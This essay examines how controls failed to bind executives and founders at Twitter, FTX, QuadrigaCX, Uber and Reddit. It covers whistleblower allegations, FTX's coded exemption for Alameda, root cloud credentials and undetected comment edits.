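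The complaint became public in August 2022. Agrawal defended the company in an email to employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Read Twitter CEO Agrawal's Memo About the Whistle-Blower* (2022). Twitter called Zatko's account "a false narrative" and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Zatko says Agrawal dismissed him for trying to correct false information given to directors. Most of what follows about 2021 is therefore one side of a dispute, although it comes with more documentation than usual. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Data Security at Risk* (2022), the web page for the hearing at which Zatko testified, lists 40 exhibits to the complaint.

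### Controls that were missing for everyone

According to Zatko, Twitter had no system for managing employees' phones, so it could not see or control thousands of devices that connected to its core systems. More than 30% of employees' computers reported that software and security updates were switched off. The complaint describes insider threats as "virtually unmonitored" and alleges that Twitter took no corrective action when it found one. Some employees repeatedly installed spyware on their work computers at the request of outside organisations. Twitter learned of this only by accident or because the employees themselves reported it.

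On 6 January 2021, when a mob attacked the US Capitol, Zatko worried that a Twitter employee who sympathised with the rioters might sabotage the service. He asked the executive in charge of engineering how to seal the production environment, the live systems that run Twitter and hold its users' data. He learned that it was impossible. All the engineers had access, and no log recorded who had gone in or what they had done.

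Zatko later made the point about logs more carefully in written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (Zatko, 2022). Asked whether Twitter would know if an employee had improperly looked at user data, he replied "In general no", though he allowed for exceptions. He blamed insufficient logging or monitoring of the logs. He based this on several occasions when he had needed to know who had used a system and colleagues had told him there was no way to find out.

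Twitter's *#Protect 2022 Strategy*, a slide deck for the board, supports the milder version. One of its goals was to log and routinely audit all employees' access to production by the end of 2022, which implies that Twitter was not yet doing so. Zatko was also behind these slides, so they are not independent evidence. But he prepared them while he still worked at Twitter, for directors and colleagues who could have objected, and he says the board and senior leadership approved the plan.

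The legible text of the complaint describes no security control that exempted executives. Some pages are blacked out, mainly those on December 2021 and January 2022. The weaknesses Zatko lists apply to the whole workforce. Phones, for example, were unmanaged for engineers and the chief executive alike. The complaint is therefore mostly evidence that Twitter lacked controls, rather than that it exempted executives from them.

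Product managers had the closest thing to an exemption. Zatko alleges that Twitter let those who decided on releases override security and privacy concerns, and even encouraged them to do so. His example is Fleets, a feature for posts that disappeared automatically. It avoided security and privacy review until the last minute, and when reviewers found serious problems, Twitter launched it anyway. Teams had to rush to fix the flaws once they affected users. Zatko says he tried to end the practice and failed. This authority came with responsibility for a product, so even a fairly junior manager could presumably use it.

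Without reliable logs, anyone senior enough to get into the live systems could have read private messages with little risk of discovery, although Zatko does not accuse any executive of doing this. Fox News reported that Senator Josh Hawley asked Alex Roetter, a former head of engineering at Twitter, whether he had had access to user data. Roetter answered under oath, "no, but I think I could have gotten it", and Hawley replied that people call that having access. For security purposes Hawley was largely right, unless Roetter would have needed someone else's approval or getting the access would have alerted somebody.

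Zatko also alleges that Twitter was not backing up any employee's computer. He says he learned in late 2021 that the backup system had never been tested and did not work, and that executives chose to end the service instead of repairing it. Several remarked that this was "actually a good thing", since Twitter could not then comply with legal requests for the data. If he is right about those remarks, the lack of backups began as neglect, but executives let it continue because it protected the company from scrutiny.

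### What the board heard

Zatko's most serious allegations about Twitter's leaders concern what they told the board. As at WorldCom, the directors could act only on the information they received, so an executive who controlled the reports to the board didn't need an exemption from any particular security rule.

In February 2021, about a week before a board meeting, Zatko presented his first findings to the senior executives. A staff lawyer then told him to give the directors a high-level oral summary instead of a detailed written report. Zatko thought this odd, but he was new and complied. He later came to see the instruction as part of an effort to defraud the board. It could also have been innocent, since lawyers often discourage written lists of a company's failings because they fear the lists will turn up in a lawsuit.

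In the oral briefing, Zatko told the directors, among other things, that 46% of full-time employees had privileged access to production. But the directors had no detailed document to compare with new figures ten months later.

Directors received accurate information again that spring. Twitter had long told them that it was close to completing a standard process for developing and testing software securely, which the 2011 order required. Around May, Zatko arranged for the board's risk committee to be told that the process was only a template, and that Twitter had introduced the template for only about 8% to 12% of its projects. A director was incensed. After the meeting, an executive phoned Zatko and said that he and Agrawal were upset with Zatko for giving the committee the accurate figures.

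Executives also intervened in an outside review of how well Twitter dealt with spam and manipulation, which Zatko had commissioned from Alethea Group, a consultancy on disinformation. When other executives heard how bad the findings were, they had Alethea send its report to an outside law firm first. According to the complaint, the firm was to remove especially embarrassing facts and return a "clean" version for Zatko. Letting the people embarrassed by an independent review edit it makes the review much less useful.

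The main dispute came in December 2021, just after Agrawal became chief executive. Zatko read the draft board papers and judged several statements misleading. He says his efforts kept the papers out of the full board meeting on 9 December. On 14 December Agrawal told him the papers would go to the risk committee unchanged, and the committee received them before its meeting on 16 December.

| Subject | What the papers told directors | Zatko's account |
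|---|---|---|
| Employees' computers | 92% had security software | The software was reporting that 30% had disabled updates or other critical safety settings |
| Access to production | A graph showed access falling | The graph covered a small subset, and the share of staff with privileged access had risen from 46% to 51% |
| Causes of security incidents | 7% came from access control | About 60% did |
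| Secure development process | Largely complete | Still in the early stages of planning |

The statements in the first two rows could be literally true. The software was installed on 92% of the computers, but its basic function was to check whether a computer was secure, and it was finding that many were not. Access may really have fallen for the few users and the one connection method in the graph. A director who checked the figures against their sources might therefore have found nothing wrong.

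Access grew more than "46% to 51%" suggests, because the company was also growing. In one passage, Whistleblower Aid gives the counts as 2,763 of 5,917 employees in December 2020 and 3,995 of 7,714 a year later, a 45% increase in the number of people who could get into the live systems. Elsewhere, the complaint puts the full-time workforce at about 11,000, which is not entirely consistent with these figures.

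An attentive director might have caught the 7% figure. The *#Protect* slides attribute 70% of an earlier set of 40 incidents to access control, along with 90% of the 20 breaches that Twitter had to report. A fall from 70% to 7% would have been a large enough improvement to question.

The best support for Zatko's account is the messages that other employees exchanged during the committee meeting, which the complaint reproduces. One wrote "This is not accurate" and called the access figures "wildly different from the overall". Another pointed out that the 92% figure counted computers that had the software, not computers in a good state. Unlike Zatko, these employees had no dismissal to contest, and they were reacting at the time. Their messages show that the figures were misleading, but do not establish who intended that. Zatko's own position is awkward because he was head of security and the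 papers were about security. He says that he recommended against them and that Agrawal explicitly instructed him to provide them.

In January Zatko began documenting what he considered fraud, and Twitter's chief compliance officer opened an investigation. Agrawal dismissed Zatko on 19 January. Within hours the compliance officer emailed Zatko's personal address to ask for his corrections, and had written at least five times by 27 January. In February Zatko sent Twitter and two directors a 27-page report, which he had to write largely from memory because he had lost access to his files.

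The compliance officer deserves some credit for persisting. Agrawal could remove the person making the allegation, but the investigation continued without him, and the directors received the corrections about two months after the meeting. If the board had needed to make an urgent decision in December, it would have relied on the wrong figures.

### A finance chief's request

Zatko mentions the first refusal only in a footnote. Around mid-2021, Twitter's chief financial officer complained to him that "a few engineers" were blocking a request to send a large collection of user emails, probably meaning email addresses, to an advertiser. Zatko told him the engineers were right. Twitter did not know where its data had come from or what it had promised users about it, so nobody could tell whether sending the list would break the FTC's order.

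Mishandling this request carried a serious legal risk for Twitter. In July 2020 the FTC had drafted a complaint accusing the company of taking phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for account security and using them for advertising. Twitter paid $150 million to settle the case in May 2022.

The engineers had far less authority than the finance chief, but he needed them to produce the list. They could also point to a specific legal risk, which is an easier objection to defend than a general feeling that the request was improper. When he went over their heads, the head of security agreed with them. A different head of security might have told them to send the list. Zatko does not report whether the finance chief then dropped the matter.

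A senior executive met similar opposition when he tried to remove a control altogether. Twitter had a tool that locked suspected spam accounts until the owner entered a code sent by text message. Shortly after Zatko arrived, an executive in charge of user growth proposed switching it off worldwide because a few people had messaged him to say it had unfairly locked them out. The head of the anti-spam team said executives had proposed this several times before, and pleaded with Zatko to prevent it. Research that Zatko ordered found that the tool was blocking at least 10 million bots a month, with an error rate below 1%. Zatko admits he can't remember whether the 10 million figure was monthly or weekly. Here too, junior staff understood the problem but needed a senior ally to resist the proposal.

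### "No limits at all"

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022 and quickly began mass layoffs. Within days of the first round, chief information security officer Lea Kissner, chief privacy officer Damien Kieran and chief compliance officer Marianne Fogarty resigned. They were the last remaining members of the committee that oversaw Twitter's data policies under a new FTC order, which the company had accepted in its $150 million settlement. Kissner later testified that layoff and cost-cutting decisions by Musk and others had impaired the company's ability to protect data as the order required, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2023).

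In December Musk invited several outside writers, including the journalist Bari Weiss, to examine Twitter's internal records. They published their findings as the "Twitter Files", a series about how the previous management had moderated content. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes a message, seen by The Washington Post, from Musk to a subordinate: "Please give Bari full access to everything at Twitter. No limits at all." A former employee told the Post that the company's earlier policies would not have allowed an outsider such access, which could have extended to users' private messages.

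Andrew Sayler, then Twitter's director of security engineering, was among the staff who had to deal with such requests. Newsday reported that he later testified that he had continuing doubts about Musk's commitment to security and privacy, partly because of how Musk asked staff to give access to unvetted outsiders.

The security staff reached a compromise in which company employees used Twitter's systems for the writers, who never received direct access. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, described the arrangement in a February 2024 letter to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. MediaPost's *Twitter Staff Defied Musk To Protect Users' Privacy, FTC Says* quotes her as writing that the staff "implemented safeguards to mitigate the risks".

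The FTC concluded that Musk nearly violated its order and that Twitter's data security employees stopped him, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). Khan believed that following Musk's instruction as given would have violated the order.

Employees arguably carried out a narrower version of Musk's order, though headlines called this defiance and The Washington Times (2024) wrote that they had disregarded his orders. The writers got enough material for a long series of articles, and Musk got the publicity he wanted. The staff withheld only unsupervised logins for outsiders, which would have endangered users. Because the writers had to go through an employee to use the system, someone who answered to the company saw each request and could object to it. It is unclear whether Musk knew at the time that his staff had narrowed the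 order, or would have insisted on the original if he had.

Because the order concerned other people's access, the case provides no evidence that anyone at Twitter could have limited Musk's own access or would have noticed him using it. Refusing an outsider a login is also much easier to justify than refusing the owner one, because an outsider has no job at the company that could require access.

Khan stated her conclusion in a letter replying to Jordan and other House Republicans, who had accused the FTC of harassing Musk for political reasons. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biden-Harris FTC Chair Lina Khan ‘Weaponized’ Agency Against Elon Musk* (2024) points out that the FTC had considered enforcing its order for years, but that Khan called for an immediate vote only days after Musk's deal to buy Twitter became public. She therefore had a reason to present the investigation as necessary,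 which justifies caution about her view of how near Musk came to a violation, a legal judgement that no court made. There is less reason to doubt the basic events, because the FTC took them from depositions and the Post had reported Musk's message independently.

### The order or the people

Khan's account leaves open what restrained Musk. Techdirt's *FTC Reveals That Twitter’s Old Security Team Prevented Elon From Violating FTC*, a commentary on her letter, credits the quick thinking of longstanding security staff. Another possible explanation is the consent order. Without it, the same staff could have cited only company policies, which a new owner can quickly change.

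The order was not enough by itself. Zatko's subordinates told him that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 version, and by his figures, the share of employees who could enter the live systems had grown in the ten years after the FTC complained about it. The order required outside assessments, but the accounting firm EY's report for 2019 to 2021 includes, as an exhibit, an assertion by Twitter's management about the security programme. Zatko suggested to the senators that companies should have to pass audits by firms they do not pay.

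He also told them that one-off fines had little effect on Twitter, since executives and investors could treat them as exceptions that would not affect future revenue. He thought continuing penalties, bans from a market and personal liability for executives worked better. This fits the two refusals reasonably well, because under a 20-year order with the threat of further fines, an engineer can tell a boss that a request would put the company in breach, which is not a matter of opinion.

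The order seems to have worked best against single, identifiable acts. An engineer asked to send a list to an advertiser, or to create a login for a journalist, can recognize the violation beforehand and refuse. When a company gradually gives another 1,232 people access to its live systems, no employee faces that choice, because each new permission looks like routine administration and no one employee is responsible for the total.

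Complying with the order also depended on staff who knew what it required. The three executives most responsible for it had left by mid-November, so in December the task fell to staff below them, during mass layoffs. Their existing knowledge was apparently enough. A new hire might not have known about the order, and would have had less standing to question the owner's instruction. Musk could also have dismissed the remaining staff and given the job to someone more compliant. The FTC might then have punished the company, but only after the outsiders had seen the data.

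The order was also valuable because it let the public learn about the refusal. The FTC had grounds to investigate after the writers boasted of how much they could see, and it could question former employees under oath. In July 2023 the company, by then called X Corp., asked a federal court to terminate or modify the order and to halt the FTC's planned deposition of Musk. The Justice Department opposed the request, citing testimony from five former employees about a "chaotic environment", and the court denied it that November. At a private company under no such order, probably only the security team would have known about a similar refusal.

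### What regulators did with Zatko's allegations

Zatko's complaint quickly drew political attention. Blumenthal (2022), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote to the FTC in August 2022 that he was especially concerned about the alleged interference with attempts to inform the board. He argued that the $150 million settlement three months earlier did not address Twitter's known security lapses because it concerned the misuse of contact details for advertising. Zatko testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 September.

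The FTC's later investigation overlapped with Zatko's concerns about access to user data, but much of what it made public was about Musk's first months in charge. The inquiry was still open in February 2024, when Khan reached a conclusion about the access order. That conclusion did not resolve any questions about the papers that Agrawal allegedly sent to the risk committee in 2021. Employees' messages support that part of Zatko's account, but it should still be treated as an allegation.

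Musk had agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for $44 billion and then tried to withdraw, and his lawyers sought information from Zatko to help him do so. If the case had gone to trial, Agrawal and Zatko could both have been cross-examined about the December papers, but Musk completed the purchase first.

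## FTX: a control coded not to apply to the founder's own firm

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers deposited and traded money and digital coins. Sam Bankman-Fried launched it with Gary Wang in May 2019 and ran it until it went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Its largest customer was Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that the two men had founded in 2017. Bankman-Fried owned 90% of Alameda and Wang owned 10%. Bankman-Fried was also the majority owner of FTX, so he controlled both the exchange's rules and the customer that would gain most from being exempt from them.

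FTX's engineers wrote an exemption for Alameda into the code of the exchange's main risk control.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, so the outline of the case no longer rests on allegations, though much of the technical detail still does. The SEC (2022) sued Wang and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda from October 2021, and the SEC (2023) sued Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, made similar claims in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2022) and *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nishad Singh* (2023). Wang, Ellison and Singh testified at the trial under cooperation agreements with prosecutors, which gave them a reason to emphasise Bankman-Fried's role.

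### What automatic liquidation does

FTX let customers trade with borrowed money. To protect the lenders, it ran software that Bankman-Fried called a "risk engine". According to the SEC, FTX told the CFTC that the engine checked each customer's collateral every 30 seconds. If the collateral was too low, the engine sold the customer's assets until the collateral was sufficient again.

Suppose a customer deposits $1,000, borrows $4,000 and buys $5,000 worth of bitcoin on an exchange that requires the customer's own stake to be at least 5% of the holding. If the price falls by 16%, the bitcoin is worth $4,200, and subtracting the $4,000 debt leaves a stake of $200, or 4.8%. The engine then sells slightly more than $200 worth of bitcoin to repay debt, which brings the stake back above 5%. If the price keeps falling, the engine keeps selling, and it should close the position before the stake runs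 out. The customer loses most of the $1,000, but the lenders get their money back.

An automatic control like this has an advantage when the customer is powerful, because no employee has to enforce it against the boss. The boss can escape it only if somebody changes the software.

### The changes to the code

*U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeals court's opinion, recounts Wang's testimony that he and Bankman-Fried built "special privileges" for Alameda into FTX's code. The regulators' complaints describe the four most important.

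| Feature | Date in the complaints | What it did for Alameda |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow negative" | Around August 2019, updated around May 2020 | Let its balance fall below zero without collateral |
| "Can withdraw below borrow" | 2019 | Helped it take borrowed assets off the exchange |
| Exemption from liquidation | Around May and August 2020 | Stopped the engine from selling its holdings |
| Credit limit | Raised repeatedly | Let it owe FTX up to about $65 billion |

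If Alameda had made the same bitcoin trade, the engine would not have sold its bitcoin at $4,200, as it would have for an ordinary customer. After a 40% fall in the price, the bitcoin would be worth $3,000 against a debt of $4,000, and Alameda could keep the trade open with its account $1,000 below zero. It could also withdraw another $5,000 of coins, taking the account to $6,000 below zero. Those coins would come from other customers' deposits, but those customers would still see their full balances on the website.

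Some accounts of the case date the exemption to 2019 and others to 2020 because they describe different features. Wang testified that the "allow negative" change was made at the end of July 2019, which fits the SEC's "in or around August". The exemption from liquidation came the following year. The SEC first dated it to May 2020, and its complaint against Singh added August. According to the CFTC, Singh wrote code that month to send an alert instead of liquidating Alameda.

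The alert turned a preventive control into a detective one. It was meant to give Alameda time to move assets into the account, not to warn the customers whose money was at risk. When Singh told Wang about the alert, Wang replied that it would probably never go off.

The credit limit worked as a check at least once. The CFTC alleges that when Alameda reached it, Bankman-Fried had the engineers raise it to a level that Alameda was unlikely ever to exceed. Wang testified about increases to $1 billion and eventually to $65 billion. The final limit was more than four times the roughly $15 billion that FTX said customers had on its platforms in 2021.

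Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried publicly denied that such privileges existed, telling The Wall Street Journal in July 2022, "There are no parties that have privileged access." The SEC said in the earlier of its two complaints that no other account could have a negative balance, but in the later one it said that a few others could, all of them under Bankman-Fried's control.

### How an innocent feature became dangerous

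The SEC concedes that when Singh and Wang first wrote this code, they did not intend to help Alameda misappropriate customers' assets. Singh's "allow negative" feature originally applied to accounts that did not trade, where a negative balance recorded money owed to FTX. Bankman-Fried's executives later extended it to Alameda's trading accounts.

There were also reasons to give Alameda some special treatment. It was FTX's main market maker, always ready to buy or sell so that other customers could find someone to trade with. FTX therefore gave it a line of credit as collateral for its many open orders. Alameda also swapped one kind of digital dollar for another on FTX's behalf, using FTX's own assets. Because Alameda kept the market running, suddenly liquidating it could have hurt everyone else on the exchange.

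These reasons could justify a limited exemption. A market maker might need a negative balance for an hour, or of a few million dollars, while it finds coins to deliver. They do not justify letting it withdraw billions and spend them on something else. Nobody appears to have restricted the exemption to its original purpose, for instance with a time limit or a cap set by someone who did not work for Bankman-Fried. Each code change may have looked minor to the engineer making it. The SEC notes that some of the changes were probably redundant, but alleges that together they allowed Alameda to withdraw without restriction.

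People often blame this code for the missing $8 billion, as the CFTC does in the summary of its complaint against Singh. The SEC gives a more complicated account, in which customers' money reached Alameda by two routes.

Alameda also got customers' money in a way that hardly depended on the code at first. FTX had no suitable bank accounts when it launched, so it told customers to wire their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. Some were in the name of North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary whose website did not mention the connection. Alameda mixed the deposits with its own money and spent them. FTX recorded the debt in an internal account called "fiat@ftx.com", without Alameda's name on it. By mid-2022 Alameda owed more than $8 billion for these deposits.

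Alameda's other route to customers' assets was its credit line at FTX. In May and June 2022, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and Alameda's lenders demanded repayment. The SEC alleges that Bankman-Fried told Ellison to draw on FTX, and that she used billions of dollars more of customers' assets to pay the lenders. Singh testified that Alameda was borrowing a total of $13 billion from FTX.

The exemptions in FTX's code also eventually helped to hide Alameda's $8 billion debt. In mid-2022 Singh's team tried to separate Alameda's debt from FTX's own, and moved the $8 billion to a new account. FTX's software automatically began charging Alameda interest on it, as it was supposed to. According to the SEC, Bankman-Fried then had the debt moved again, to an account that paid no interest and was linked to a person with no apparent connection to Alameda. He later called this "the weird Korean account".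 The CFTC says that it had the same exemption from liquidation as Alameda's main account and the same "allow negative" setting, which Singh had written to record debts to FTX.

### Keys, signatures and dissent

John Ray replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. In April 2023, he and the bankrupt companies published a 45-page report on FTX's controls. Crowdfund Insider's *First Interim Report on FTX Failure* quotes the report's conclusion that the group was "tightly controlled by a small group of individuals". Ray was in a legal fight with the former managers, so he had an interest in making them look bad, but much of what he described was also visible in the systems he had taken over.

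A private key is a secret string of characters that lets anyone who has it send the contents of a cryptocurrency wallet anywhere, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Careful exchanges keep most of their keys offline and require several people to sign a large transfer. FTX kept almost everything in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet, and did not require a second signature, according to a summary of the report reposted by Binance, a rival exchange. FTX stored the key to one wallet, which held more than $100 million of the cryptocurrency ether, without encryption.

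It is less clear how many people could use the keys. According to Binance's summary, any employee could transfer millions of dollars, but that may be too broad. Ray (2022) told a House committee in written testimony that senior managers could get into the systems that stored customers' assets, and that no controls stopped them from redirecting those assets. At the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX, by contrast, the danger was that only the founder held the keys.

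An August 2021 policy of FTX's Bahamas company, which the CFTC quotes, required two signatories for all customer accounts, either two directors or one director and a senior manager. Even if the company had followed the policy, both signatories could have been people who owed their jobs to Bankman-Fried.

The keys were unprotected because a control was missing, not because executives were exempt from one. Even if Singh and Wang had refused to write the exemption into the code, someone with the right keys might still have been able to move the coins, so removing the exemption would not have been enough to secure customers' assets.

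The loans to executives show a similar lack of separation. The SEC alleges that Bankman-Fried signed promissory notes for more than $1.3 billion from Alameda between March 2020 and September 2022. He signed at least two of them both as the borrower and, as Alameda's chief executive, as the lender.

According to crypto.news' *FTX debtors publish report on FTX group's control failures*, the debtors also described a culture of repressing dissent. Their main example was Brett Harrison, the president of FTX's US exchange, who had argued with Bankman-Fried and Singh about how they ran the company. The company cut his bonus, and an in-house lawyer told him to apologise to Bankman-Fried for raising his concerns. He refused and later resigned. Harrison was one of the most senior people outside the inner circle, so those below him presumably took his treatment as a warning.

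### Who knew, and who could have found out

Wang and Singh knew about the exemption because they had written it, and Ellison knew because she used it. All three testified that Bankman-Fried was behind the fraud. Bankman-Fried testified that he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion, and that his biggest mistake was not having a dedicated risk management team. Singh testified that Bankman-Fried had been "unsurprised" by the $13 billion figure. The jury did not have to rule on each conversation, but its verdict is hard to reconcile with Bankman-Fried's account of what he knew.

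Other engineers might have found the exemption, since Singh managed about 20 of them and the setting's name, "allow negative", indicated what it did. But the setting would not have shown how much Alameda had borrowed. The engineers who worked on separating the debts in mid-2022 were better placed to see the amount. That project failed after several months, partly because FTX lacked records of where the money in some accounts had come from. The CFTC alleges that only a small circle of insiders understood that Alameda was taking customers' assets.

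FTX's lawyers saw even less. They drafted the loans to executives, but Bankman-Fried admitted that he had not told them the money came from customers. Can Sun, the general counsel, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing funds. Parker recounts that Sun told him the facts did not support any of the theoretical justifications, and that Bankman-Fried was "not surprised at all".

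Outsiders had little chance of discovering Alameda's exemption. The audited accounts that FTX gave investors did not mention Alameda's credit line. Separately, Singh backdated transfers at Bankman-Fried's direction to add $50 million to FTX's 2021 revenue, then lied to the auditor about them, which resembles the management override that auditors worry about. Most internal messages were deleted automatically after a limited time, which would have left fewer for an investigator to read later.

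Insiders who knew about the arrangement did not stop it. Singh testified that he wanted to resign because he was becoming party to "something heinously criminal". He stayed, and the SEC alleges that he withdrew about $6 million for himself in September and October 2022, when he already knew that Alameda could not repay its debt. No one at either company had authority over Bankman-Fried. The arrangement ended because of a leak to the news site CoinDesk, which published details of Alameda's balance sheet on 2 November 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them.

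### The conviction and the appeal

The jury found Bankman-Fried guilty of all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the conviction and the forfeiture on 12 June 2026.

Bankman-Fried's main argument on appeal was that Kaplan had stopped him from showing that customers would get their money back. He said that FTX and Alameda were only short of cash, and that many of their investments later did well. White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that one of these investments, a stake in the AI company Anthropic, helped to repay customers.

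The court rejected this defence. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court had held that a person commits fraud by using a material lie to get someone to hand over money, whether or not the victim ends up poorer. Bankman-Fried had deprived customers of their money as soon as he moved it to Alameda under false pretences, however sincerely he expected to return it.

The same reasoning explains why an exchange would liquidate customers automatically. A customer whose bitcoin the engine sold might have believed, perhaps correctly, that the price would recover. The control protected lenders by selling regardless of what customers believed. Because Alameda was exempt, other customers' money depended on Bankman-Fried's beliefs about prices.

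Bankman-Fried also argued that Kaplan should have let him testify more about the lawyers who had worked on FTX's documents, because he said their involvement supported his good faith. Kaplan had first questioned him without the jury present, then let him discuss only the lawyers' role in the document-retention policies. Parker agreed with Kaplan that the rest of the testimony could mislead jurors, because the lawyers had not known how Bankman-Fried was using customers' money.

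Bankman-Fried also argued that Sullivan & Cromwell, the bankrupt companies' law firm, had helped prosecutors so extensively that it was part of their team. Prosecutors should therefore have had to search its files for evidence in his favour, he said. The court disagreed, noting that the firm had not presented the case to the grand jury, taken part directly in the prosecutors' witness interviews or had a meaningful role in their strategy. It also rejected his claim that the forfeiture was unconstitutionally large. Parker acknowledged that $11 billion was a large sum when many victims might recover their losses, but Congress had tied the amount to what the offender gained.

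Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week as the ruling. In September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and the forfeiture, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

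## Founders who hold the master credentials

Founders rarely ask for a root credential, because they get one when they sign up for a service. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other companies, the email address and password used to open an account become the login of the "root user". *ACCT.02*, part of AWS's security guidance, says that this user has full ownership of the account and that nobody can change its permissions. A startup with one account therefore can't limit what the root user may do, only who can sign in as that user.

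The founder who registers the company's internet domain usually sets up its first database too. Whoever controls the domain can redirect the company's email, including password-reset messages from other services. In the first weeks there may be nobody else to hold these credentials, so the founder ends up with all of them without anyone having decided on an exemption.

### One company at 5, 50 and 500 people

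Imagine a company that sells booking software to vets. Its founder opened the cloud account on her laptop before she hired anyone.

When the company has five people, the founder is still the only one who can sign in as root. The password is in her own password manager, and the second login factor is an app on her phone. This is mostly reasonable, since five people who all do everything can't separate many duties. At this stage, AWS largely recommends leaving the root user alone by creating an ordinary administrator account for daily work and not creating root access keys, the long-lived credentials that programs use to log in. She could also let a co-founder keep the second factor, but then she would have to find him whenever she needed to sign in as root, and she probably won't bother.

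By the time the company has 50 people, three engineers run the systems and the founder has stopped writing code. AWS suggests giving the root password to one group of administrators and the second factor to another, so that signing in requires a member of each. It also recommends a shared email address for the account and an alert whenever anyone uses it. None of this is difficult, but it wins no customers, and nothing breaks if the company puts it off. Somebody also has to raise the subject, and an engineer who joined six months ago may worry that asking the founder for her password will sound like an accusation.

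At 500 people, the company has a head of security and dozens of cloud accounts. AWS advises removing the root credentials from all of them except the management account, which controls the rest. Even if the security team does this and takes over the management account's password, the founder may still be able to get in through account recovery. Someone who has lost the root password and every second factor can regain access with the account's email inbox and phone number, and AWS warns that no one person should have both. If the recovery number is still the founder's mobile and the old address still forwards to her, she can get back in, though she may not realise it. An auditor who asks who has the root password will get a correct answer that doesn't include her.

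Uber, the ride-hailing company, was late to restrict a master credential that it had shared widely instead of leaving with a founder. *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, a Federal Trade Commission complaint revised in 2018, alleges that until about September 2014 Uber let all its programs and engineers use a single AWS key with full administrative power over its stored data. By that December, Uber had more than 160,000 active drivers. An engineer had posted the key publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and in May 2014 an intruder used it to open a file with over 100,000 drivers' names and licence numbers. Uber didn't find out until September. A shared key also weakens any audit log, since the entries don't identify the person who used it.

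### QuadrigaCX

QuadrigaCX was once Canada's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Gerald Cotten co-founded it in 2013 and died in December 2018, when almost none of his customers' assets were left on the platform. The fullest account is *QuadrigaCX* (2020), by staff of the Ontario Securities Commission, the province's markets regulator. They spent about ten months on it and analysed more than six million transactions. Their conclusions are official but untested, because no tribunal or court heard the case and Cotten could not respond to them.

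From 2016 Cotten was the only director and officer, and he alone controlled customers' cryptocurrency. One of his contractors told the investigators that "Gerry was the gatekeeper." Cotten ran the exchange from wherever he was, with a team of remote contractors who each saw a small part of it.

Cotten also controlled the exchange's internal ledger, which did at least as much damage. He could type a balance into an account under a false name, usually "Chris Markay", and trade with it. One of these fake deposits was for C$100 million. Suppose he credited himself with $1,000 that did not exist and used it to buy a bitcoin from a customer. If the price rose to $1,200, he could sell the coin, pay the customer and keep $200. If it fell to $600, he still owed the customer $1,000, and he took the missing $400 from other people's deposits. The staff calculated that he lost about C$115 million this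 way, and another C$28 million trading customers' assets on outside exchanges.

With segregation of duties, someone other than the founder would have counted the coins in Quadriga's wallets, compared the total with the customer balances in the ledger, and seen the gap. The platform tracked what it owed customers, but investigators found no accounting records from 2016 onwards and no evidence that anyone adequately tracked the company's assets.

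Cotten traded with fake balances from the launch in December 2013, and was a party to at least 87% of the trades between bitcoin and Canadian dollars in the first full year. His co-founder, finance chief, lawyer and accountants all left in early 2016, when he gave up on listing the company on a stock exchange. Having colleagues before then hadn't prevented the fake trading. To stop it, they would have needed access to the wallets and the ledger, and a reason to compare them.

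Customers began complaining about late withdrawals in early 2018. Cotten blamed a bank that had frozen C$26 million of customers' money in accounts connected to a payment processor, but the freeze explained only a small part of the shortage. After his death the new directors suspended the platform, and in February 2019 it filed for protection from its creditors. It owed more than 76,000 clients C$215 million, and the bankruptcy trustee recovered or identified C$46 million.

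The Ontario Securities Commission's *Downfall of Quadriga (2018)* found that the exchange was already in crisis and would most likely have collapsed even if Cotten had lived. According to the investigators, he had already emptied the wallets, so a sealed copy of every key would not have let his successors recover the missing funds. Many people had believed that the funds were locked in wallets whose keys died with him, and so took the case as a warning about lost keys.

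The regulator decided against enforcement proceedings because Cotten was dead and Quadriga was bankrupt. Instead it published the review, which it rarely does. Canadian regulators had already issued guidance in January 2020 on when exchanges that hold customers' coins fall under securities law.

### Reddit

Steve Huffman co-founded the discussion site Reddit and returned as chief executive in 2015. In November 2016 he secretly edited comments on a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Users there had been swearing at him by his username, "spez", and he replaced it with the names of the forum's moderators so that the insults seemed aimed at them. He said he had done this "for about an hour", according to Fortune (2016).

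Reddit normally puts an asterisk beside an edited comment. *Reddit's CEO Edited User Comments* (2016) quotes the journalist Amelia Tait, who pointed out that the comments the chief executive edited had none. She thought this especially serious because two months earlier a user had been taken to court over his Reddit comments. If the chief executive can rewrite a comment without leaving a mark, a court has less reason to trust that the named user wrote it.

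The forum's users had a record that Huffman did not control. Flores reports in *Reddit CEO Admits He Changed Comments Critical Of Himself* that they posted an archived copy of the thread from before the changes, so anyone could compare the two versions. The archive worked much like an audit log on a separate machine, except that outsiders kept it and it existed only by luck.

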